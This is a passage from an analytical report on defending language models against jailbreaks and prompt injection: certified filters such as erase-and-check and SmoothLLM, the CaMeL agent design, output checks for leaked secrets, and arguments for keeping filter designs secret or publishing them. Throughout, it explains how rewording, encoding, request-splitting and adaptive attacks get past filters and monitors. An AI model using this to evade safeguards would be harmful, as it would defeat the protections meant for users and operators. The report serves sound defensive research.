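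Glukhov and colleagues make a related argument about encoded answers. An encoded answer is as dangerous as the original to someone who can decode it, and an output filter has no way to detect which codes a user can decode. Any text could be a dangerous answer in some code, so a filter that must never pass a dangerous answer in any code has to block every answer. They concede that this proof does not apply to filters that judge the prompt and answer together, as exchange classifiers do.

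Splitting up a request also has limits, because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a forbidden text, because only someone who already has the text can put the letters in the right order. The danger therefore depends on how much of the necessary expertise is in the parts and how much is in combining them. Glukhov and colleagues say this has to be assessed case by case. Batch-level monitoring may reveal that several requests belong together, but only if the company can connect the accounts that sent them.

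They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control what each user and program can access, instead of relying on a model to recognise bad text.

### Erase-and-check

Some filters come with a proof that they will catch every attack of a particular form. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced one called erase-and-check. They designed it for attacks such as GCG, which add a string of tokens to a harmful request. The operator chooses an ordinary filter and a maximum number of tokens to erase, *d*. The procedure is then:

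1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Do the same with the last two tokens erased, then the last three, and so on up to *d*.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request *P* when it has no suffix. The attacker adds a suffix of *m* tokens, where *m* is at most *d*. When the procedure erases the last *m* tokens, exactly *P* remains. The filter flags it, so the procedure blocks the prompt. It makes no difference which tokens the attacker chose, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker has the filter's weights and unlimited computing power. For any set of harmful requests,

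share blocked after an attack ≥ share the filter flags without one.

A developer can therefore find the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed rate was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. A small classifier based on DistilBERT, a public language model, reached 100% on 120 of them. Kumar and colleagues had trained that classifier on other requests from AdvBench, so it might miss a larger share of requests from other sources. Even for similar requests, a perfect result on 120 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

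The guarantee becomes much more expensive if the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. To cover up to three tokens scattered through a 100-token prompt, the procedure has to try erasing every possible set of up to three:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 checks.

| Added tokens covered by the guarantee | Checks for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 in a single block anywhere | 1,811 |
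| Up to 3 scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 scattered anywhere | About 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues timed the procedure for scattered tokens, using the DistilBERT classifier. On average, a prompt took 0.32 seconds when the procedure erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Their prompts must have been far shorter than 100 tokens, since erasing up to six of 100 tokens requires about a billion checks, which a single chip couldn't run in 28 seconds.

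More checks also give the filter more chances to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. Erasing the last two words of "How do I kill a stalled program?" leaves "How do I kill a", which a filter might flag. If each check had a 0.1% chance of this error, independently of the others, 21 checks would flag about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks about 84%. The real increase should be smaller because versions of the same prompt are similar, so the checks aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues also limited the increase by training the DistilBERT classifier on shortened versions of harmless prompts. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the false positive rate was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, both far too high for a large service.

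A faster version checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes written to fool the DistilBERT classifier. But this version has no guarantee, and the attack didn't take the erasing into account.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that GCG suffixes usually stop working if a few characters change. It makes *N* copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate test decides which answers are harmful. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the majority.

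The guarantee assumes that a suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack always fails once *k* or more of the suffix's characters have changed. From this, Robey and colleagues calculate the probability *α* that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence works if at least half the copies fail:

probability of stopping the attack = Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

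Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. Ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time if *α* is 0.8, but only 0.2% of the time if *α* is 0.1, so voting helps only when the attack fails on most altered copies.

The random changes resemble a key, since they are new for every prompt and the attacker can't predict them. But the attacker doesn't need to if the attack prompt still works after almost any small change. Spotlighting with random markers has the same weakness.

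SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to the defence. SmoothLLM's random changes prevented a direct search, so they attacked a smooth substitute for it and transferred the results. These attacks worked no better than the original. PAIR, which uses a language model to reword requests in ordinary English, was harder to stop. Its success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

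Ten copies require ten times as many model calls, and altering the text makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy in another version, which answers the original prompt if the vote finds no attack.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption behind the guarantee and found that it rarely holds. Changing more characters made attacks succeed less often, but the success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. One of the paper's fitted curves for GCG attacks on Llama 2 gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten character changes and levels off at about 4.3%.

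Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most *ε* after *k* changes. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but an operator has to estimate *ε* by testing known attacks, and a new attack may be less fragile. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks that resemble those tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

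### Why these guarantees do not cover rewording

No later attack can disprove the theorem behind erase-and-check, but the theorem applies only if the prompt contains the original harmful request with at most *d* tokens added. Attackers can get around this by rewriting the request as a story, because there may then be no set of tokens whose removal restores the original. SmoothLLM relies on the attack failing when a few characters change, but a story with some typos still has the same meaning.

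Pratap and colleagues tested this with the same six models and 100 handwritten jailbreaks, none of which a perplexity filter had flagged. They also tried two related defences. Semantic smoothing paraphrases the copies instead of adding typing errors. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each copy and has the model fill in the gaps.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
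| None | 13.3% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% |

None of the defences made much difference on average. Erase-and-check gave the same result whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the explanation that these jailbreaks have no separate part to remove. Paraphrasing is unlikely to stop reworded attacks like these, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning that makes the prompt an attack.

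Results varied a lot between models. SmoothLLM appeared to raise the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typing errors made the model less likely to recognise a request it should refuse, but the rise could also be chance, since they made 30 such comparisons and would expect one or two differences this large even if the defences had no effect. The success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, although a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model comply more often. The figures therefore can't show small effects, but they do show that jailbreaks copied from public websites, by people who knew nothing about the defences, worked about as well with these defences as without them.

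Newer guarantees also cover only a limited number of changed tokens, and rewording a request can change all of them. For example, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens from the model, repeat this many times and take a vote on the results. They also train the model to judge incomplete prompts. This cut the success rate of attacks like GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the guarantee doesn't extend to full rewording.

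The published condition for the guarantee also appears to be too weak. Suppose 60% of the votes are correct and the attacker's tokens appear in half of the samples. The attacker might change every vote in those samples, which could leave as few as 10% of all votes correct, yet the result would still qualify for the guarantee.

To guarantee that a filter catches every rewording of a harmful request, a developer would have to define which texts share the request's meaning and prove that the filter flags all of them. Nobody has such a definition, and filters exist largely because the boundary between harmful and harmless text is so hard to specify.

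### Fixing an agent's actions in advance

Prompt injection is easier to limit, because the attacker usually wants an AI agent to take an action, such as sending a file or making a payment. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls these actions with ordinary software. It extends a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, one that plans the work and another that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works.

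1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that sets out which tools the agent will use and how information will pass between them.
2. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information that the program needs. It has no access to tools and can't give instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of information to keep track of where it came from and how the agent may use it.
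4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's security policies and stops the call if it would break one.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in a colleague's email. The planning model writes a program with two steps, finding the address and sending the notes. An attacker who has tampered with the email can't add a third step that makes a payment, because the planning model finished the program without reading the email. The attacker can still replace the address, but a policy can prevent harm, for instance by allowing the agent to send private notes only to people already in the user's contacts.

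An attacker who has the models' weights, the interpreter's code and the policies still can't add an action to the program by changing a document. This guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the policies cover the actions that matter, and the user's request is trustworthy.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while the agent completed a comparable share of its tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure there than restricting which tools the agent can use, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, or Spotlighting, and the loss of usefulness was comparatively modest.

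How limiting this is probably depends heavily on the task. The agent can easily plan to find an address and send a file. It can't plan for a request like "Do whatever my manager's email asks", because the actions depend on text the planning model isn't allowed to read. An operator could permit such requests by loosening the rules, but then the email would control the agent's actions again.

CaMeL also gives less protection when the attacker only wants to influence the agent's reply to the user. A false product review can still affect a summary of reviews, even if the agent takes only the planned steps. CaMeL doesn't stop jailbreaks either, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whose request the planning model treats as trusted.

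*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists several similar controls that other researchers are developing, including FIDES, which labels information by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and AgentSpec, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. The paper's own work is on detectors, which can depend more on secrecy. One detector, which compares prompts with known attacks using a table of words with similar meanings, caught 19 of 20 injections when the attacker didn't know the table and none of the 20 when the attacker did.

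### Checking answers for known secrets

Software can also check a model's answer before the user receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including a login token. The attacker was a language model that sent ten prompts per round, read the replies and rewrote its most successful attempts. Both the attacker and the chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's optional safety filters turned off.

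They scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret it revealed, 0.1 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. They ran nine set-ups, including one with no defence, which failed almost at once. The table shows how long seven others lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9.

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Input filter (a list of suspicious patterns and a language model as judge) | 39 |
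| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model to give the system prompt priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check | Did not fail in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Did not fail in 500 rounds |

The output check was simple code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran each of the two set-ups that included it three times and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

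They attribute the difference to what each kind of filter has to recognise. An attacker can ask for a secret in countless ways, and an input filter has to recognise all of them. The output check only has to compare the reply with a few known strings. Its result depends only on the text of the reply, so it doesn't matter how the attacker got the model to write it.

However, Deep and colleagues measured leaks in a way that made a perfect result almost certain. The scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets and of phrases from the system prompt, and the output check blocked those same copies. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in a simple code, the check would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded leaks. Glukhov and colleagues had described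 this weakness three years earlier.

The final set-up combined all the defences except the output check. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no reply scored above 0.1. Since a single secret was worth 0.3, the attacker never got a whole one. The study therefore doesn't show that an output check is the only defence that can protect a secret. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

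Deep and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether as a safer approach. If looking up an order requires a password, the chatbot's model can ask a separate program for the order, and that program can supply the password. The model never receives the password, so it can't reveal it, even in code. This protection would hold even if the attacker completely controlled the model's answers. However, the attacker might still get the program to look up someone else's order unless the program checks who is asking.

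### Which rules software can enforce

Software can enforce a rule even against an attacker who knows everything about it if the software can check the rule without judging what a text means and the attacker can't reach the goal without going through the check.

| Rule | Can software enforce it exactly? | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list | Yes, if every payment goes through the check | Get the agent to pay an approved supplier the wrong amount, unless another rule limits it |
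| A chatbot must not reveal a password it never receives | Yes | Try to misuse the program that holds the password |
| A chatbot must not reveal a password in its prompt | Only exact copies of it | Get the password in a code or in pieces |
| A web page must not mislead an agent's summary | No, the agent has to use what the page says | Put false claims on the page |
| A chatbot must not help anyone make a weapon | No, this depends on meaning and on what the user already knows | Reword, encode or split up the request |

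Many of the worst results of prompt injection are actions that software can check in this way. Jailbreaks are harder to prevent because the harm usually lies in the information itself, which can be expressed in any form the user can understand. Glukhov and colleagues consider a chatbot that accepts only approved questions and gives only approved answers. Its developer could in principle check every combination in advance, but this would be extremely expensive, and the chatbot would be little more than a large table of answers.

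A company with a general-purpose chatbot therefore still needs filters that judge meaning, and none of these proofs guarantees that such filters will catch a reworded request. The company can apply exact rules to users, such as allowing work on malware only from accounts whose owners it has verified. Such a rule can be public, but it protects only as well as the company checks identities and keeps approved accounts from being stolen.

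## Arguments for keeping a defence secret and for publishing it

A company that needs a filter to judge meaning also has to decide how much to tell people about it. Security engineers have argued about this choice since the 1970s, mostly for operating systems, bank machines and encryption. Many of their conclusions depend on how often an attacker can try and how quickly a defender can fix flaws, and both differ between kinds of prompt filter.

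### The case for open design

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, open design, extends Kerckhoffs's rule from ciphers to computers in general. Under this principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without compromising it, and a sceptical customer can check whether it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder added that keeping a widely distributed design secret is unrealistic.

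Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, describes what can happen without such review in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that had existed for about 20 years. Some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them, so the lack of published attacks did not show that the processors were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

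Attempts to suppress such findings can also backfire. In 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting cash-machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. The three had published their attacks just before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Supporters of open design still keep some secrets. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that the important choice is which secrets to rely on. Keys make better secrets than algorithms because a defender can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage if one leaks. A defender can also calculate how long it would take to guess a random key, but can't do the same for an algorithm. The post adds that militaries sometimes have no such choice. For example, a navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the route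 secret. Operators of prompt filters are in a similar position, because most filters have nothing that works as a key.

### When hiding a defence works

Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". The law professor Peter Swire tried to explain this difference in a 2004 article that sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders (summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*).

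| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a weakness in an army's defences mostly informs the enemy, because the army can give orders to its own troops privately. The maker of a popular program can't warn every user about a weakness without attackers hearing too, and outsiders who learn of it may know how to improve the program.

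Swire explained the difference between physical and computer security in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). His main example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees it can walk around it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best under three conditions:

- The attacker gets only one try, or very few.
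- The attacker learns little from each try.
- The attacker can't pass on what they learn.

Attacks on firewalls, mass-market software and encryption usually meet none of these conditions. An attacker can fail safely, try again with almost no effort or expense, and post a successful method for everyone else to use.

A trespasser can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Swire concluded that secrecy remains useful for surveillance even when attacks are frequent. This supports keeping the details of account monitoring private, but only if attackers can't see the monitor react. The group monitor that Sabolić and colleagues defeated blocked prompts immediately, so attackers could see its reactions. A monitor that silently records suspicious accounts for later review would reveal less.

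Defenders can also change a defence so that what attackers have learned about it is no longer useful. Swire suggested shipping a program in many slightly different versions, or changing its defences at random intervals, so that each attack is like a first attack again. LLM salting applies the same idea to language models.

Critics objected to the model's assumptions. Adam Shostack pointed out in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and will make bad decisions if they underestimate it. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, argued in a mailing-list reply, *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), that Swire had misunderstood attackers, who normally study a program on their own computer, where they can restart it as often as they like, before approaching the real target. Swire answered that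 this isn't possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel accepted that web applications were an exception, but one of very few.

Swire did not think that knowledge always spreads quickly. Security experts told him that many attackers followed a script written by someone else and gave up if one step failed. Later evidence confirms that publication can help attackers in the short term. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared software flaws that their finders had fully disclosed with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. The study covers specific flaws, so its findings apply less directly to publishing a general design.

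### Attacks that are hard to invent

Even an attacker who can read a whole design may not work out how to break it. Dusko Pavlovic, a computer scientist, bases an argument for secrecy on this in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power, but also that someone will find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic questions the second assumption. He distinguishes the computation needed to run an attack from what he calls its logical complexity, the computation needed to find the attack from a description of the system.

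Pavlovic imagines a cipher for which any successful attack would provide a proof that P ≠ NP. This is the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe it, so a proof probably exists, and the attack might be quick to run. But nobody has found a proof despite decades of trying. Pavlovic remarks that the cipher could safely protect a bank account holding $1 million, because the prize for a proof is the same amount.

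Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) had this property to a lesser degree, since it was cheap to run but took months to design. The difficulty of designing an attack protects a filter only until one person invents the attack and shares it. This protection may also be weakening, because the AI agents in *Claudini* built better attacks by combining published ones.

Pavlovic also argues that defenders should study their attackers while hiding their own methods. An attacker outside a fortress needs to find only one gap in the wall, but once inside, they have to hide every clue, because the defender can recognise them from just one. In his simplified game of territory, a defender who only repairs the wall eventually loses, while one who gives up some ground to observe the attacker can win. Pavlovic warns that profiling people this way causes many false positives and can drive attackers deeper into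 hiding. His game also assumes that the attacker keeps taking the ground the defender gives up, which a careful attacker might not do.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Both sides agree that openness makes flaws easier to find, but they disagree about who benefits. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, which Anderson presented in 2002, showed that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under certain assumptions.

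He started from a model of how software becomes more reliable as testers find and remove flaws. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that the next hour reveals a security failure is about

*E* ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. Suppose *K* is 1 and testers spend 10,000 hours on an open system. An attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining flaw.

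Now suppose that closing the system makes everyone take five times as long to find flaws. In 10,000 hours, testers do only as much useful work as they would in 2,000 hours on the open system. They leave more flaws behind, so an attacker with open access would find one in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker is also working on the closed system and needs about 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours, the same as before.

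The result assumes many independent flaws of the same general kind, which people find at random and developers fix immediately. Real systems can differ from these assumptions, and Anderson wanted to direct attention to the differences that matter in practice. Several of them apply to prompt filters.

**Testers may have better access than attackers.** If a company tests for 10,000 hours with full access and attackers work from outside, the attacker in the example needs 50,000 hours. This is the strongest argument for keeping a filter's weights private. Anderson expected this advantage to be small for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more work than a few dozen employees. A company that runs automated attacks against its own filter may keep more of the advantage.

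**There may be too many flaws to fix.** Anderson considers a system with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours finds about a thousand, so the attacker's flaw has a 99.9% chance of remaining. Prompt filters have this problem because people can reword a request in countless ways.

**Flaws may be related.** Retraining a filter on one kind of attack can remove many weaknesses at once, as it did for PIGuard. Related flaws also help attackers, as universal jailbreaks show.

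**Repairs may be slow.** Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. He and his colleagues once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Openness helps defenders only if they act on what reviewers find, though the threat of publication may prompt them to.

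### The precedent of spam filters

For more than 20 years, email providers have run text filters against people who adapt to them. Many early spam filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights and blocked messages with a high total. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 5, and a spam message scores 8. If the spammer knows words that each lower the score by 0.1, adding 30 of them gets the message through. A spammer who has to guess might pick words that lower it by only 0.02 on average, and would need 150 of them.

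In Lowd and Meek's tests of two kinds of spam filter, spammers who could send test messages got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words to each message. Those who received no feedback needed up to 150. Hiding the filter's responses therefore made the attack less efficient but didn't prevent it, since anyone can guess which words are common in ordinary email.

Spam filters have remained useful because email providers keep retraining them on messages that users report as spam, and also check the history of the sending server, which a spammer can't improve by rewording the text. Secrecy isn't essential to this approach. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, has public code and rules, but it also includes a component that learns word weights from each site's own email. An attacker can read how that component works without knowing a particular site's weights.

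Prompt filters face a harder problem than spam filters. Spammers usually need to reach many people, so a filter that stops 90% of their messages removes most of their income, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. Users also report spam that gets through, whereas a successful jailbreaker has no reason to tell the company. Prompt injection is closer to spam in this respect, because the victim may notice an unwanted payment or email and complain.

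### When honest people misjudge a hidden rule

People other than attackers also adapt to filters. Researchers in strategic classification study what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better result from an automated decision. A common example is a bank that approves or rejects loans. Most of this research assumes that applicants know the bank's rule, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the bank hides it.

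Their model gives an applicant 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features *x* who knows the rule *f* changes them to whichever features *u* maximise

*f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*),

where *c* is the cost of the change. Approval is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody pays more than 2 to get it. If the bank hides its rule, applicants respond to an estimate of it, *f̂*, based on what happened to people they know. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

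err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

which is the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess minus its error rate when they know the rule.

A small mistake in guessing a secret threshold can have a large effect. Suppose applicants with a true score of 60 or more will repay their loans, and anyone can raise their score by up to ten points, for instance by opening another credit card. The bank expects this, so it sets its threshold at 70. If the threshold is public, everyone from 60 to 70 moves up to 70, and the bank approves exactly the right people. If it is secret and applicants believe it is 68, those between 60 and 68 stop at 68, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing. The bank rejects both groups, so a two-point error in the guess leads to wrong decisions across a ten-point range.

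Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes in this way would have been approved under the public rule. Secrecy can still help the bank if most of these people were bad risks, so the price of opacity is sometimes negative. In experiments with loan data, this price could be quite large, and secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections. Secrecy also did not stop people from studying SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system. Volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer it.

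Similarly, a chemist whose question a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks might rephrase it or ask for special access, but only if they can tell what the problem was. If they give up, the company may lose a customer and never hear about the mistake.

The theory is a much weaker argument for publishing how a filter calculates its score. The bank can allow for gaming because applicants can raise their scores by only ten points. No threshold can allow for gaming of a prompt filter, because an attacker can reword a prompt with almost no effort and change its score as much as necessary, provided that the request remains intelligible to the model.

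### Hosted filters and downloadable filters

Under Swire's conditions, the case for secrecy is different for a filter that runs on a company's servers than for one whose weights anyone can download. The table adds speed of repair to these conditions, which determines how long attackers can use a weakness once it is found.

| | Hosted filter | Downloadable filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of tries** | Depends on the price of queries and accounts, and on how quickly the company closes accounts | Unlimited, and nobody else can see them |
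| **Learning per try** | As little as one bit, if the company hides scores and reasons | The exact score, and which changes would lower it |
| **Sharing** | Easy | Easy |
| **Speed of repair** | One update protects every user | Each operator has to install the new version |

Aitel's description of attackers fits downloadable filters exactly, because attackers can practise in private and send the real target only a finished attack. With a hosted filter, they have to practise on the company's servers, which limits how many times they can try only if the company notices the queries and makes it hard to continue.

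A company that hosts a prompt filter can hide much about it, including its scores and the reasons for its decisions, but an attacker can make up for this by sending more queries. How much hiding the scores and reasons helps therefore depends on how many queries the company allows.

A filter can't stop people from posting a jailbreak that works, whether its design is secret or public. A company can read the same forums as the attackers, and bug bounties pay people to report weaknesses privately. Swire raised the possibility of bribing a talented hacker to keep quiet. Reading forums and offering bounties don't help against someone who keeps an attack for their own use or sells it discreetly.

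**Speed of repair.** When Anthropic replaced a classifier after the suspension of Fable 5, the new version applied to all users of the model. The developer of a downloadable filter can publish a new version, but some operators will keep using the old one. Anderson cites security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that fixing flaws publicly may do net harm, because the repaired software is hardly any safer while unrepaired copies become trivial to attack. Attackers can also keep old versions and compare them with the new one to see what changed.

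Keeping a downloadable filter's design secret is therefore nearly useless, and the developer might as well publish it and benefit from outside review. An operator could still hide which filter it uses, but Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can often find out by sending prompts. A hosted filter falls between Swire's pit and his firewall. Secrecy can delay an attack on it, which helps if the company uses the time to watch for attackers and improve the filter.

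The case for secrecy is probably strongest for an AI agent that only a company's own employees can use. An outsider who emails it a prompt injection may get one try and no reply, and so have little chance to refine the attack. This advantage largely disappears if the agent is a commercial product, since the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

### What researchers have measured

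The best-tested premise is that knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. This knowledge helped moderately against MELON, which was already failing, but with it BPJ went from never beating the group monitor to nearly always beating it. The benefit varies a lot between defences, and two examples aren't enough to predict how large it would be for another filter.

Researchers have also measured how many queries some attacks need, but mostly on accounts that the companies had agreed not to close. They still largely have to assume how many queries an ordinary attacker can send before a company reacts, and how much hiding a filter's scores helps. The work on spam suggests that feedback makes an attack more efficient, but nobody appears to have tested the same attack on one prompt filter twice, first showing the attacker its scores and then only its verdicts.

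There is less evidence on sharing and repair. Public jailbreaks circulate, and old ones sometimes work on new models. The 2015 study measured how disclosure affects the spread of attacks on ordinary software, and its findings may not apply to jailbreaks, which often need no technical skill to use. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's safeguards is a single case, and it doesn't show how long the new classifier would withstand a determined attacker.

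The main argument for openness, that outside review makes a filter stronger over time, is also untested for prompt filters. Outsiders quickly found a weakness in the first Prompt Guard, but this doesn't show that filters become stronger as a result. Anderson suggested studying software that had split into an open and a closed version. For filters, a developer could train two from the same starting point, publish one, repair both as people report weaknesses, and after a year compare how much work it takes to break each.

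## Deciding which details of a safeguard to publish

A company doesn't have to choose between publishing a whole filter and hiding all of it. Swire's conditions for useful secrecy can favour hiding one part of a filter and publishing another. Anyone can find out in a minute that a chatbot refuses questions about nerve agents, so hiding that rule achieves little. The filter's weights, on the other hand, would let an attacker practise in private for as long as they liked. A company can therefore decide about each detail separately by asking four questions:

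1. What would an attacker gain from it?
2. What would users and outside reviewers gain?
3. Could an attacker learn it anyway by sending queries?
4. How quickly could the company change it after a leak?

The third question matters because if people can learn a detail by querying the filter, hiding it mainly affects honest people. An attacker may send hundreds of test prompts to find out what a filter blocks, but a chemist with one question probably won't. The fourth question comes from Kerckhoffs, who wanted the secret part of a system to be easy to replace.

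### A worked example

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot on its own servers. A probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also looks for patterns across accounts and closes any account that triggers too many blocks.

The table gives a reasonable decision for each detail. Its times are rough estimates, based partly on the 18 days or less that Anthropic needed to train a new classifier after the suspension of Fable 5.

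| Detail | What attackers gain | What users and reviewers gain | Could queries reveal it? | Time to change it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the filter exists, and what it covers | Very little | Users know why a request failed | Yes, within minutes | Not relevant | Publish |
| Architecture | A plan for building a substitute | Reviewers can spot gaps between the parts | Partly | Months | Publish the outline, but not which models the filters are built from |
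| Test results and failure rates | An idea of whether an attack is worth trying | The best evidence of whether the filter works | Roughly, with many queries | As long as it takes to improve the filter | Publish overall figures and what the testers knew |
| Known weaknesses | A working attack, or a strong hint | Other developers can check their own filters | Yes, but it may take months | Days to months | Tell affected developers first, then publish by a deadline |
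| Written rules | The border between allowed and forbidden requests | Users can rephrase or ask for special access | Mostly | Hours to rewrite, weeks to retrain | Publish the policy, but not the full text used in training |
| Training data | Material for a substitute, and harmful answers | Reviewers can look for missing topics and languages | Only indirectly | Weeks or months | Describe it, and show it to trusted testers |
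| Weights | Unlimited private practice | Reviewers can test thoroughly | No, only a rough imitation | Weeks | Withhold, except from trusted testers |
| Thresholds | Little without the scores | Little, since error rates are more useful | Not as numbers | Minutes | Withhold |
| Reasons shown for a block | Feedback on each attempt | Users can correct misunderstandings | Yes, every block shows them | Hours | Name the topic, but not the score or the layer |
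| Monitoring and ban rules | Ways to avoid getting caught | Users learn what happens to their data and how to appeal | Limits yes, methods of linking accounts hardly | Hours or days | Publish that monitoring happens and how to appeal, but withhold the methods |

How much one detail helps an attacker also depends on which others they have. A threshold of 0.62 is nearly useless to someone who never sees a score, but someone who has stolen the filter's weights could use it to check privately whether a prompt would pass. With both the architecture and the training data, an attacker could build a much closer substitute for the filter than with either alone. The company therefore has to consider what its earlier papers revealed before it publishes another detail.

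### The harder decisions

The written rules consist of a policy that tells users which requests the service allows and a longer text that guides the classifier's training. Publishing the policy helps honest users a great deal and gives attackers little they couldn't learn from a few dozen prompts. The longer text is more useful to an attacker, who could use it to generate training data similar to the classifier's. If the filter were a language model acting as a judge, its exact instructions would be more useful still, because the attacker could give them to the same kind of model and practise attacks on it.

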